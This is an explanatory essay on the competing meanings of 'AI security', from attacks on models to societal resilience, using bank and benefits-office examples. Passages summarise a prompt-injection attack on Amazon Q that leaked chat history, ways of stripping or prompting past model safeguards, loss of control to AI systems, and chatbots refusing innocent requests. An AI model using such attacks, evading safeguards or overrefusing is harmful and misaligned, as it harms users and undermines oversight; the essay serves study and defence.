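# What "AI security" means when it covers society as well as AI systems

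## The different meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" has at least three meanings in technology and public policy. Engineers mostly use it to mean defending an AI system against attackers. Officials often use it to mean defending a state against threats that involve AI. In its broadest sense, it concerns whether AI systems and the political, economic and social systems around them keep working under stress. The neighbouring fields of AI safety and AI ethics cover much of the same subject matter under other names.

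Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score every card payment for fraud, and blocks any payment that scores above a threshold. One weekend in December, the model gives wrong scores, so payments on stolen cards go through while several thousand honest customers have their cards refused. The cause could be an attack. *Safeguarding AI*, a primer from the US think tank R Street, lists fraud detection among the everyday uses of machine learning that are open to malicious manipulation. But the model may also have failed because Christmas shopping looks different from the data it was trained on.

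So what failed? That depends on what one wanted to keep secure.

The bank's engineers will look at the model. If a gang sent it small test payments to learn which kinds pass, the engineers will retrain it and watch more closely for probing. A security service will want to know whether a foreign state was behind the gang and was rehearsing for something larger. A consumer regulator will start with the customers. Someone who cannot pay for the week's food has been harmed whether or not there was an attacker, and the regulator will check whether the bank refused people from some districts more often than others. The central bank will look at the payment system. If six banks bought the same model from one supplier, all six will go wrong on the same weekend and shops may stop taking cards, which no single bank's engineers would foresee.

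These inquiries can reach opposite conclusions about the same weekend. The engineers may find that nobody tampered with the model, while the regulator finds that thousands of people lost money. The payment system may have had no trouble because people paid in cash.

In another version of the story, the model works as designed. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) separates AI that misbehaves without an attacker, AI that an attacker manipulates, and AI that an attacker uses as a tool. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice to persuade a customer to send the money herself is using AI as a tool. The bank's model may score that payment as normal, since the real customer made it from her own phone.

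### Six words

In the study of international relations, the thing someone tries to keep secure is called the *referent object*. For the central bank in the example, it is the payment system.

An *adversary* is a person, group or state that harms or exploits a system on purpose. The gang with the stolen cards and the Christmas rush can produce the same wrong scores, but only the gang is an adversary.

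In engineering, *security* usually means protection against an adversary, as when the bank hides the blocking threshold and logs everyone who queries the model. *Safety* means preventing harm, as when the bank checks before launch that the model will not freeze the account of a customer who is merely travelling abroad. Authors draw the line between the two differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws it by intent, placing accidents under safety and attacks under security. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse, which puts the fraudster with the cloned voice under safety. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop could not agree on one definition of safety. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*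 (2025) groups their proposals by whether safety concerns the state of the system, its adversaries or the people around it, and adds that people may still feel unsafe near a system that meets the technical definitions.

Research funding has followed the distinction between "safety" and "security". Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that the foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excludes research on securing those systems against adversaries. A separate programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, is called "Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception".

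*Robustness* is the ability to keep working acceptably under disturbance. A fraud model is robust if it still catches fraud during the December shopping rush. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, finds many competing uses of the word. In computer vision alone, it has meant accuracy on held-out test images, performance on blurred or damaged images, and resistance to attack. The existing European standard for neural networks requires a robust system to maintain its performance under *any* circumstances, which, taken literally, is a requirement no real system could meet. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act for themselves, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a fraud model that blocks honest customers from one district in every season and under every attack is robust but still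 harmful.

When robustness fails, a system needs *resilience*, the ability to absorb a disturbance, recover from it and adapt afterwards. The bank is resilient if its staff can review payments by hand on Saturday, restore last month's model on Sunday and change their testing by spring. The meaning of resilience also depends on the referent object. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies "adversarial resilience" to a technical system, an AI agent that can withstand, detect and recover from exploitation. Bengio and colleagues apply the word to society instead, and mean how well its systems withstand a shock, recover from the harm and adjust afterwards. Two officials could therefore both promise "resilient AI" while one spends money on better agents and the other on, say, keeping cash in circulation. An older survey, *Towards Resilient Artificial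 Intelligence* (2021), does not choose between the two, because it holds that a technological system cannot be treated as isolated from the society that uses it.

### How the phrase moved

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent account of the phrase's history. According to this research agenda, led by staff at Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI systems) and the research institute RAND, the phrase's meaning has shifted dramatically within about a decade.

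Early work dealt with *adversarial machine learning*, the study of how to deliberately make a model go wrong. Some researchers altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. Others studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data. This work assumed that the model, like the bank's, was a small part of a larger product and had one bounded job, such as recognising images or flagging fraud.

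General-purpose models then changed AI security. Gekker and colleagues date the change from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and see it speeding up from 2023. One model could now write code, answer customers and support decisions across a whole organisation, so a single compromise could spread much further. Models also became worth stealing. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, embody billions of dollars of research, and a thief who copies them has the model. Security work therefore expanded to include guarding weights, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI to defend ordinary software, and containing AI agents that may act maliciously. Containing agents stretches the idea of an adversary, because the attacker may be the system that security work was supposed to protect.

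Gekker and colleagues use this middle sense, taking AI security to be what arises where cybersecurity and AI meet. They note that some people now extend the phrase to cover AI's whole role in national strategy, but they mostly set that broader meaning aside.

Governments include national security in what they call AI security. NIST, the US standards agency, lists a workshop on data centres among its AI security efforts and describes data centres as critical to national security, economic strength and technological dominance. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In October 2026 AISI joined the National Cyber Security Centre and two government departments in issuing the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), whose title presents the state as what needs defending. The government also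 used wider meanings that week. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it presented advanced AI as a matter of "democratic power" as well as national security.

Some of the older researchers dislike this move. The founder of an Australian AI security company argues, in the post *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, that the phrase now often means stopping rival states from stealing the models of companies such as OpenAI. This changes what is being protected from the technology to the firm that builds it. The post is weak evidence of the field's overall view, because the founder sells the kind of work that the post describes as neglected, and the forum LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against AI-written text. The distinction is still sound, because a laboratory can secure its weights perfectly and still sell a model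 that any stranger can trick.

Gekker and colleagues give their history in two paragraphs and cite no count of how people used the phrase from year to year, though they propose a large survey of exactly that. Their history also covers only one part of the world. CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes AI security concerns as having begun with social matters such as bias and misinformation and only later extended to cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security. Part of the difference may be due to translation, since Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Still, anyone who dismisses the broad sense as a recent corruption of a narrow original needs to specify whose usage they mean.

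### Is clearer terminology worth the trouble?

A group of specialists thought so, within limits. Gekker and colleagues drew up a list of candidate projects for the field, and 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society rated each for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the efforts already under way. The score was then

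cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

where the added 1 stands for the new project, so that the credit divides equally among everyone working on the problem.

"Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" scored 0.51, the tenth-highest score among 68 projects. It is ninth in the published table of the most cost-effective priorities because the table leaves out a higher-scoring project on auditing, which appears on the list of most important priorities instead.

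The taxonomy ranked high mainly because the experts gave it low scores for effort and existing work, not because they thought it very important. Its importance score averaged 15.2, after the researchers converted the experts' marks of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. With ten raters, one five and five fours would be enough to produce about that figure. A national strategy to deter the theft of AI models, the top project for importance, averaged 46.9 but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Working backwards through the formula gives a divisor (effort and existing work together) of about 30 for the taxonomy and about 260 for the deterrence strategy.

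The panel was small, and the organisers recruited it largely through professional networks. Irregular also has a commercial interest in several of the recommendations. According to the disclosure statement, these include security testing, auditing, partnerships and standards. It does not list the taxonomy, which therefore seems less open to bias than some other results. The panel's range of expertise is a bigger limitation here. The organisers record the participants' expertise as cybersecurity and AI, AI policy and national security, or both. They record no specialists in ethics, economics or the study of institutions, the fields that would be most relevant to the broad meaning.

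Gekker and colleagues argue that a glossary could resolve only some disagreements over words. A shared definition ends those that are misunderstandings. Where a disagreement comes from different assumptions or goals, they recommend recording it instead of trying to settle it with a definition. They also warn against adopting a standard too early.

### The definitions, and where they part

Five positions matter for what follows:

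- Broad AI security is the robustness and resilience of AI systems and of the social, political and economic systems they interact with.
- System security is the protection of an AI system's data, model and operation from deliberate attack.
- The national-security sense is the protection of a state against threats that AI creates or increases.
- AI safety in its narrow technical sense, which leans heavily on robustness, is the prevention of unintended harm from how a system behaves.
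- AI ethics is the study and practice of making AI fair, accountable and respectful of rights.

Many writers use more than one of these meanings at once. For example, Nguyen's *Securing Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, connects securing AI systems to the trust that democracies rely on, so it covers both the protection of systems and the health of institutions.

Some of the disagreement is about scope. A definition of AI security that covers the bank's model, its customers, the payment system and public trust in all of them may not exclude anything. People also disagree about how to measure security. The bank can count missed frauds, but it is much less clear what anyone would count to learn whether a society is robust. Another dispute is over how much harm AI has actually done to political, social and economic systems so far. Some people who agree about the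 facts still disagree politically about whether it helps to call unfair refusals or lost trust a *security* problem, and whether the name a government gives its policy changes what it protects.

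## The broad definition: secure AI systems in a resilient society

The broad definition of AI security requires both AI systems and the societal systems they affect to be robust and resilient. An AI system includes the model, the data it learned from and the software that connects it to the outside world. The societal systems are any political, social or economic systems that rely on AI or have to cope with other people's use of it, such as courts, elections and payment networks.

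The best reason to cover both AI systems and society under one heading is that the amount of harm depends on both. The same mistake by the same model can waste someone's afternoon at one institution and make them lose their home at another. An institution in trouble can also make its own model worse.

### A benefits office under strain

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 honest people and 20 fraudsters apply to a housing benefit office in a normal week. A model reads each application and approves it for payment or holds it for a caseworker. The model wrongly holds 4% of the honest applications, which is 40, and correctly holds 80% of the fraudulent ones, which is 16. The caseworkers can check 100 held applications a week, so they check all 56. Honest people whose applications the model holds get their money a few days late.

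Then AI assistants get good at filling in benefit forms. They help people who used to give up on page nine to finish, and honest applications rise to 1,500 a week. But a gang uses the same assistants to invent tenants, and fraudulent applications rise to 500 a week.

The model also gets worse at recognising honest people. It had learned from old cases to treat near-identical wording in several applications as a sign of fraud, which made sense when only gangs copied and pasted. Now honest people who use the same assistant send in near-identical wording too. The model wrongly holds 10% of their applications, or 150 a week. It still holds 80% of the gang's applications, or 400, and the office pays the other 100.

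So 550 held applications arrive each week, and the caseworkers can still check only 100. If they take the oldest first, then for someone who joins the queue after *n* weeks of this,

waiting time in weeks = n × (h − c) ÷ c,

where *h* is the number of applications the model holds each week and *c* is the number the caseworkers can check. Here that comes to four and a half extra weeks of waiting for every week the flood lasts. Someone who applies after four weeks waits another 18, which is long enough to lose a flat. The model's error rate on honest people rose two and a half times, while their wait went from a few days to about four months.

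If the engineers repair the model so that it again wrongly holds only 4% of honest applications, 60 honest people a week join the queue instead of 150. But the gang's applications are still in the queue, and the wait still grows by 3.6 weeks for every week of the flood. Only a model that never held an honest application would spare every honest applicant, and no such model exists.

Suppose instead that the office can call in enough retired caseworkers to check 550 applications a week. Nobody waits longer than about a week, even though the model is no better. But the office is now paying for more than five times as many checks, and it still pays out on 100 applications a week for invented tenants.

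Without either repair, the office's problems also affect the model. With 1,800 applications waiting, managers tell caseworkers to spend five minutes on each one, and the caseworkers start rejecting most of what the model held. The office's database stores every rejection as a confirmed fraud. In spring the engineers retrain the model on that database, and it learns to classify honest people with AI-written forms as fraudsters. The effect is much like data poisoning, except that the office corrupted its own data without any attacker.

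The damage also spreads outside the office. Tenants fall behind with their rent, and landlords start eviction cases in a court that already has a backlog. A newspaper reports that the office pays invented tenants, and a rumour goes round that the money will run out by June. People who had planned to apply in summer apply now, which makes the office's queue longer.

An engineer who sees the job as keeping attackers out would concentrate on the 100 invented tenants who get through each week. That is worth doing, but the broad definition also covers the honest people in the queue, the corrupted database and the overloaded court.

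### Where the idea comes from

Most of the people who developed the ideas in this view were writing about subjects other than AI, or about only part of the problem.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) supplied the idea that people, and not only states, should be secure. Its *Human Development Report 1994* includes a chapter called *New dimensions of human security*, in which UNDP complained that governments had understood security too narrowly, as the defence of territory and national interests or the avoidance of nuclear war. Most people worry more about whether they will have enough to eat or keep their jobs. UNDP defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, together with protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of daily life". It sorted the threats into seven categories:

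- Economic security is an assured basic income, usually from work but in the last resort from a public safety net.
- Food security is physical and economic access to basic food at all times.
- Health security concerns disease and access to health care.
- Environmental security concerns water, land, air and natural disasters.
- Personal security is freedom from physical violence, including violence by the state.
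- Community security, according to GDRC's *Human Security*, a short summary of UNDP's categories, covers the protection of cultures, languages and shared values and the prevention of ethnic conflict.
- Political security, in the same summary, covers human rights and protection from state repression, including freedom of speech, of the press and of voting.

The benefits office is a public safety net, so a tenant who waits 18 weeks for it has lost economic security in UNDP's sense. The definition applies whether a gang or a staff shortage caused the wait. UNDP wrote that people can lose their security through wrong policy choices, the forces of nature or both.

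UNDP's strongest evidence that institutions matter is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people although the supply of food grains per person was 9% higher than in 1941. War spending had pushed up prices, and many rural workers could no longer afford to eat. The colonial government did nothing to stop hoarding, organised far too little relief, and was still denying the famine in October, when 100,000 sick and destitute people were on the streets of Calcutta. UNDP concluded that timely government action could probably have averted the famine.

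UNDP also held that early prevention costs less than late intervention, but its evidence for this is weaker. It put the cost of HIV/AIDS in the 1980s at roughly $240 billion, and suggested that a few billion dollars spent on primary health care and family planning could have helped contain the disease. That may well be true, but the comparison does not show how much of the $240 billion this would have saved.

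Human security also adds a test of how people fare to the broad definition of AI security, which covers only whether systems keep working. If the benefits office clears its queue by rejecting all 1,800 waiting applications, the office has recovered by the broad definition, but the honest applicants are worse off than before.

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde widened security in a different way in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They divided it into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. By "societal" they meant the survival of a collective identity, such as a nation or a religion, not whether hospitals and benefits offices keep running. The book is also the best-known statement of the theory of *securitization*, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures,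 so it is as useful to critics of the broad view as to supporters.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies a broad idea of security to AI. It covers digital security (such as automated hacking) and physical security (such as attacks with drones), as an engineer would expect, but also political security, where the worry is that AI will automate surveillance, persuasion and deception.

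Brundage and colleagues give a good reason to expect floods like the one at the benefits office. Convincing attacks used to take a lot of labour, so attackers had to choose between many crude attempts and a few convincing ones. AI weakens that trade-off. It also makes surveillance cheaper. Governments can already gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments find it too expensive to use the data efficiently. The authors also point out that political bots can matter without changing anyone's vote. If bots make people trust less of what they read online, groups that thrive on low trust gain an advantage.

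Brundage and colleagues count as malicious any practice intended to compromise the security of "individuals, groups, or a society", but every threat they analyse comes from someone who means harm. They deliberately leave out indirect threats such as mass unemployment. They also leave out threats that arise between actors who are not malicious, such as competitors who cut corners on AI safety to get ahead of each other, though they call these threats "real, important, and urgent". In the benefits office example, they would cover the gang but not the retraining mistake. So they are a source for the political part of the broad view, but not for its treatment of accidents.

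In *Entanglements and Exploits*, a paper about social media, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) object that older security frameworks protect either a technical system with clear boundaries or a state. On a social platform, the people at risk are often a community, and the danger comes from how technical and social systems are entangled. For example, a thousand people could report a harmless account for abuse until the platform suspends it. No one would have broken into anything, and the software would have worked as designed. Goerzen and colleagues propose *sociotechnical security*, which involves looking for threats in how participants interact. They describe the paper as exploratory, so it is better read as a proposal about where to look than as evidence of how often such harm occurs.

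Some contributors to the 2018 report on malicious use later helped extend the idea of security to accidents, for one part of society. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a society *epistemically secure* if it reliably averts threats to the ways it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. The threats come from what they call "adversaries and blunderers", where blunderers do damage without meaning to. At the benefits office, a blunderer could be a housing charity that wrongly advises everyone to apply twice and so doubles the queue.

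Seger and colleagues ran workshops on imaginary but plausible crises and became wary of fixing threats one at a time. For example, so much information now competes for people's attention that an important message may never reach those who need it. A government could respond by sending more messages, but these would take up even more attention. Seger and colleagues recommend mapping the whole system first, then examining it as an adversary would.

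### A bank run on paper

A more recent project shows what such a map looks like. In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts to work through four crises. Demos describes epistemic security here as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, follows one of the crises, a run on British banks, from start to finish:

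1. Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about the banks over a long period.
2. Small, real thefts from bank accounts come to light, and the same states present them as evidence of a cover-up. People stop believing official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through messaging apps, helped by deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries) of trusted financial figures.
4. Banking apps slow down and fail because so many people are moving money.
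5. One bank asks the Treasury for emergency support, and people take this as proof that the banks are collapsing.

The banks in this story are sound at first. By the fourth step, people who believe the rumour have broken the banking apps, which makes the rumour more believable. A safeguard on any single model would not stop this cycle.

The scenario is fiction, but Seger supports it with a real case. In 2019, Metro Bank customers withdrew money after false rumours spread on WhatsApp. The bank was solvent, but its share price had been falling, which was enough to make the rumours believable. This is good evidence that a rumour can set off a run on a sound bank, but it doesn't show what AI adds, because the rumour did not need AI. Seger also reports that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and something like the riots that followed the Southport attack in 2024.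 That is encouraging, but she does not say how many scenarios never came true.

The experts' recommendations cover seven areas: AI risk management, local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, crisis rules for online platforms, and government preparedness. Most of this work would be worth doing even if AI did not exist. A supporter of the broad view can reply that some of the protection against AI still has to come from it.

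### Why not just limit the models?

Someone might accept all this and still think it would be simpler to control the AI. If the assistants refused to write false applications, the benefits office would not receive so many.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, explain why that answer gets weaker over time. They distinguish *capability-modifying* measures, which change what AI systems can do or who can use them, from *adaptation*, which takes the spread of a capability as given and changes the rest of society so that less harm follows. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. An OECD estimate they cite puts preparation at about 27% of climate finance.

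Bernardi and colleagues mainly argue that matching any given model gets cheaper every year. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps one day private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be undesirable as well as impractical.

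Safeguards inside the models also have limits. Some developers release models without them. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply, and people without the weights can bypass many of them with carefully written prompts. Weights can also leak, as Llama's did one week after Meta began offering the model to researchers.

Safeguards that do work may block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a bioterrorist but also a student or a scientist working on a disease. At the benefits office, an assistant that refused to help with benefit forms would stop the gang, but it would also turn away the extra 500 honest people a week who could not finish the form without it.

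This argument is strongest for a fixed level of capability. Bernardi and colleagues accept that rules aimed at the best models of the day may stay more workable, and they want companies to release such models in stages so that society has time to adapt. That time may be short. Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. The rapid spread of capabilities weakens limits on models but also makes it harder for society to adapt in time, so the argument supports both limiting models and helping society adapt, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

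They divide adaptation by the point at which it interrupts the harm. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into a company's systems by sending an email tailored to one person.

| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Spear phishing (Bernardi and colleagues) | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use of AI | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Make applicants prove their identity before they apply |
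| Defence | The first harm, once the use has happened | Train staff and warn them about suspicious emails | Keep reserve caseworkers and retrain the model on cases they have checked properly |
| Remedy | The later damage, once the first harm has happened | Keep some false documents on the company's servers | Pay a provisional sum to anyone who has waited two weeks |

The benefits office shows why it would be a mistake to choose only one row of the table. Provisional payments would keep honest tenants in their homes, but they only make sense if the identity checks already work. The gang submits 400 of the 550 applications that the model holds each week, so without working checks, nearly three-quarters of the payments would go to fake applicants.

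Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation, attacks on critical infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They make no claim about how likely these threats are or how well the measures would work. The scheme seems to fit some cases better than others. For a manipulated election, the extreme remedy is to hold the vote again, and they cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as precedents. For loss of control, the proposed remedy is that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, much as competition authorities act against companies. But if people had lost control, their agencies might no longer be able to do that. Society would therefore have to rely mostly on avoidance, for example by limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy.

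Bernardi and colleagues also have their own definition of "resilience". They call a society resilient to AI if it is good at repeating a cycle of three steps: find and assess the risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they worked. This definition describes adapting to a shock, which is different from absorbing one, and an institution can be good at one and bad at the other. A benefits office with plenty of reserve caseworkers would get through the flood without learning anything. An office with no reserves might redesign its form very well by autumn, but its tenants would already have lost their homes.

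### Where the idea stands in 2026

In 2026 the idea appears in two major international documents on AI risk, under the name "societal resilience".

Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, give societal resilience a section in their chapter on risk management, alongside technical safeguards and open-weight models. They also treat effects on the labour market as a systemic risk, whereas the 2018 report on malicious use set mass unemployment aside. In other respects, their 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered, to others. It also deals only with general-purpose AI, so it covers the assistants that write the benefit applications but not a screening model with one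 narrow job.

The Singapore group made a bigger change in 2026, when it added societal resilience to the three research areas in its 2025 agenda: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. It argued that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The group wants companies and governments to prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, build AI that favours defenders, and share incident reports. It also wants the public to get better at recognising scams and propaganda.

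Another goal is to help institutions recover from disruption. This goal is the most relevant to the benefits office, but it takes up only one line in the agenda's list of goals, probably because the agenda covers technical research and excludes policy research. As a result, even though resilience is one of the agenda's main headings, the agenda has little to offer someone who runs an institution and wants to know how many reserve caseworkers to keep.

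The agenda goes into more detail on AI agents, calling for ways to identify them and trace what they do. If every assistant carried an identifier, the benefits office could notice that one operator had sent in 300 applications. Compliance is uneven so far, and some popular agents ignore even the simple files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. More generally, the Singapore group points out that people get better at resilience through practice but have few chances to practise. It advises learning as much as possible from the harms that AI causes now, before larger ones arrive.

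AISI also has a team for societal resilience, but both international documents describe their subject as AI safety. A search for only "AI security" will therefore miss much of the work on the broad idea.

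## Security and robustness as properties of the AI system

Many engineers would accept the account of the benefits office but object to calling all of it AI security. They would take responsibility for the model that wrongly holds honest applications and for the gang that learns to get past it, but they would call the shortage of caseworkers a staffing problem and leave the overloaded court to the justice ministry. On this narrower view, security and robustness are properties of the AI system that can be tested without knowing who will use it, much as a watch can be tested for waterproofing without knowing who will wear it.

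### Two definitions, divided by intent

Lin and colleagues express this view in two definitions. An AI system is safe if it does no accidental harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It is secure if it can withstand deliberate attacks on its data, its algorithms or the way it runs. The first definition includes institutions as possible victims of the system's mistakes, but neither definition covers how well institutions cope with those mistakes.

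Lin and colleagues define a security problem by three elements: an *asset* (something of value), an *adversary* who wants to damage or exploit it, and a *vulnerability* that lets the adversary do so. At the bank, the asset is the fraud model's ability to tell stolen cards from legitimate ones. The adversary is the gang, and the vulnerability is that anyone can send small test payments and see which ones pass. If the bank faces only a Christmas rush and no gang, it still has an asset and a weakness, but the problem is one of safety because there is no adversary.

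Security then means preserving the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which information security specialists call the *CIA triad*. Qi and colleagues use the triad to sort the known attacks on AI.

| Property | Meaning | An attack on it | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can get at restricted information | Membership inference, which means working out from a model's answers whether it learned from a particular record | A landlord works out that a tenant has applied for benefits before |
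| Integrity | The system does its job, and its data stay intact, without unauthorised interference | Evasion, which means altering an input so that the model misjudges it | The gang rewords its applications until the model approves them |
| Availability | Authorised users can use the system when they need it | Sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use up as much time and energy as possible | Someone floods the model with such inputs, and it stops processing applications |

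A single attack can damage more than one property. Qi and colleagues describe an attack on Q, Amazon's AI assistant for businesses, in which planted text caused the assistant to produce a malicious web link. Clicking the link sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server. The planted text damaged the assistant's integrity, and the user lost confidentiality as a result.

NIST's official taxonomy is similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, it adds a fourth aim, misuse, in which attackers get around a model's restrictions. It leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

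Misuse is awkward for a definition based on attacks against the system. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice with software that has no restrictions to get around. She has not attacked its data, algorithms or operations, so the formal definition of security does not cover her, although Lin and colleagues say elsewhere that security includes deliberate misuse. Her fraud is hardly an accident either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a separate word, "abuse", for cases such as a criminal training an AI hacker to break into a website, and uses "security" when a criminal fools somebody else's face recognition system.

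It can also be hard to tell what someone intended. Rescorla points out that chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users learn to try again with a plea such as "I will get fired if you don't help". An attacker might type the same thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, legal and AI specialists, gives the example of someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera, who may be attacking the system or may just have sensitive eyes. The bank has the same difficulty with a small payment from an unfamiliar shop, and its engineers may have to fix the weakness before they know which kind of problem it was.

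### A checksum and a secret key

Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to explain why it matters whether anyone meant harm, even if the bank loses the same money either way. Alice sends Bob a message over a line where random noise may change part of it, so she adds a *checksum*, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob does the same calculation on the message he receives and checks that the two numbers match.

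The sum of the digits makes a very simple checksum. Alice sends "pay 250" and adds a 7. If noise turns the message into "pay 260", Bob gets 8 and knows that something went wrong. (Real checksums also catch many errors that this one misses, such as "pay 520".)

Now suppose Eve controls the line and wants more money. She changes the message to "pay 950", works out the new checksum, 14, and sends both. Bob's sum matches, so he pays. A cleverer checksum would not help, because Eve can calculate any checksum that Alice can.

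Alice needs a *message authentication code*, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. A checksum is S = CRC(*m*), where *m* is the message and CRC is a common checksum formula. The authentication code is S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is the key. Eve does not know *k*, so she can't produce a code that matches "pay 950".

Testing an AI system against noise reveals little about how well it withstands tampering. A fraud-detection model may cope well with mistyped addresses and missing fields but still fail against a gang that chooses its entries to avoid detection.

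The comparison makes AI security look easier than it is in one respect. Alice's secret key lets her use an authentication code to detect both noise and deliberate tampering, but a fraud model has no equivalent of that key. The gang's payments arrive in the same form as everyone else's, so the model has to classify them by their content.

### Average losses and worst-case losses

The difference between noise and tampering also shows up in how engineers measure a model. Suppose a model with internal settings *θ* receives an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*. The *loss* L(*θ*, *x*, *y*) measures how bad the model's answer is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers usually try to make the average loss small:

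ordinary risk = E[ L(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ],

where E stands for the average over the inputs they expect. With the simple loss, this is the model's error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker into the formula. The attacker may add a change *δ* to each input, as long as its size is at most *ε*, and picks whichever change makes the loss largest:

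adversarial risk = E[ max L(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with the maximum over all *δ* of size at most *ε*.

A model has high *adversarial robustness* if this second number is small. When *ε* is zero, the attacker cannot change anything, so the two formulas give the same result.

Suppose the bank's model gives ten fraudulent payments the scores 45, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70, 75, 80 and 90, and blocks everything above 50. It misses only the payment that scores 45. If the gang can lower any score by up to 10 points through small changes, such as buying from a different shop, the payments at 52, 55 and 58 also get through. The same model's error rate on fraud is therefore 10% by the first formula and 40% by the second.

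Even the second formula understates the bank's risk, because it assumes the attacker chooses the change but not the payment, and so averages over all ten payments. A gang that could predict the scores would send only the four payments that work and succeed every time.

Mądry and colleagues used the formula to train image classifiers as well as to test them. Their method, *adversarial training*, works like this:

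1. Start with an image and pick a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If a pixel has moved by more than *ε*, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.
5. Adjust the network so that it does better on the altered image, then move on to the next one.

This works only if steps 1 to 4 find something close to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that a much worse change is hard to find by this kind of search, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that none exists.

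Their best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. For small colour photographs, the figure was 46%. Both networks did better, at 95% and 64%, against weaker attackers who could not see inside them. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, calls an attacker who knows everything about the model "white-box" and one who can only send inputs and read outputs "black-box". A "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

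Mądry and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that secure neural networks were within reach now looks too hopeful. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes a decade of slow progress even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and argues that language models have made the job harder. One difficulty is defining *ε*, the limit on an attacker's changes. For a photograph, it can be a maximum change to each pixel. It is much less clear what would count as a small change to a request in English, or whether an attacker would care about keeping the change small.

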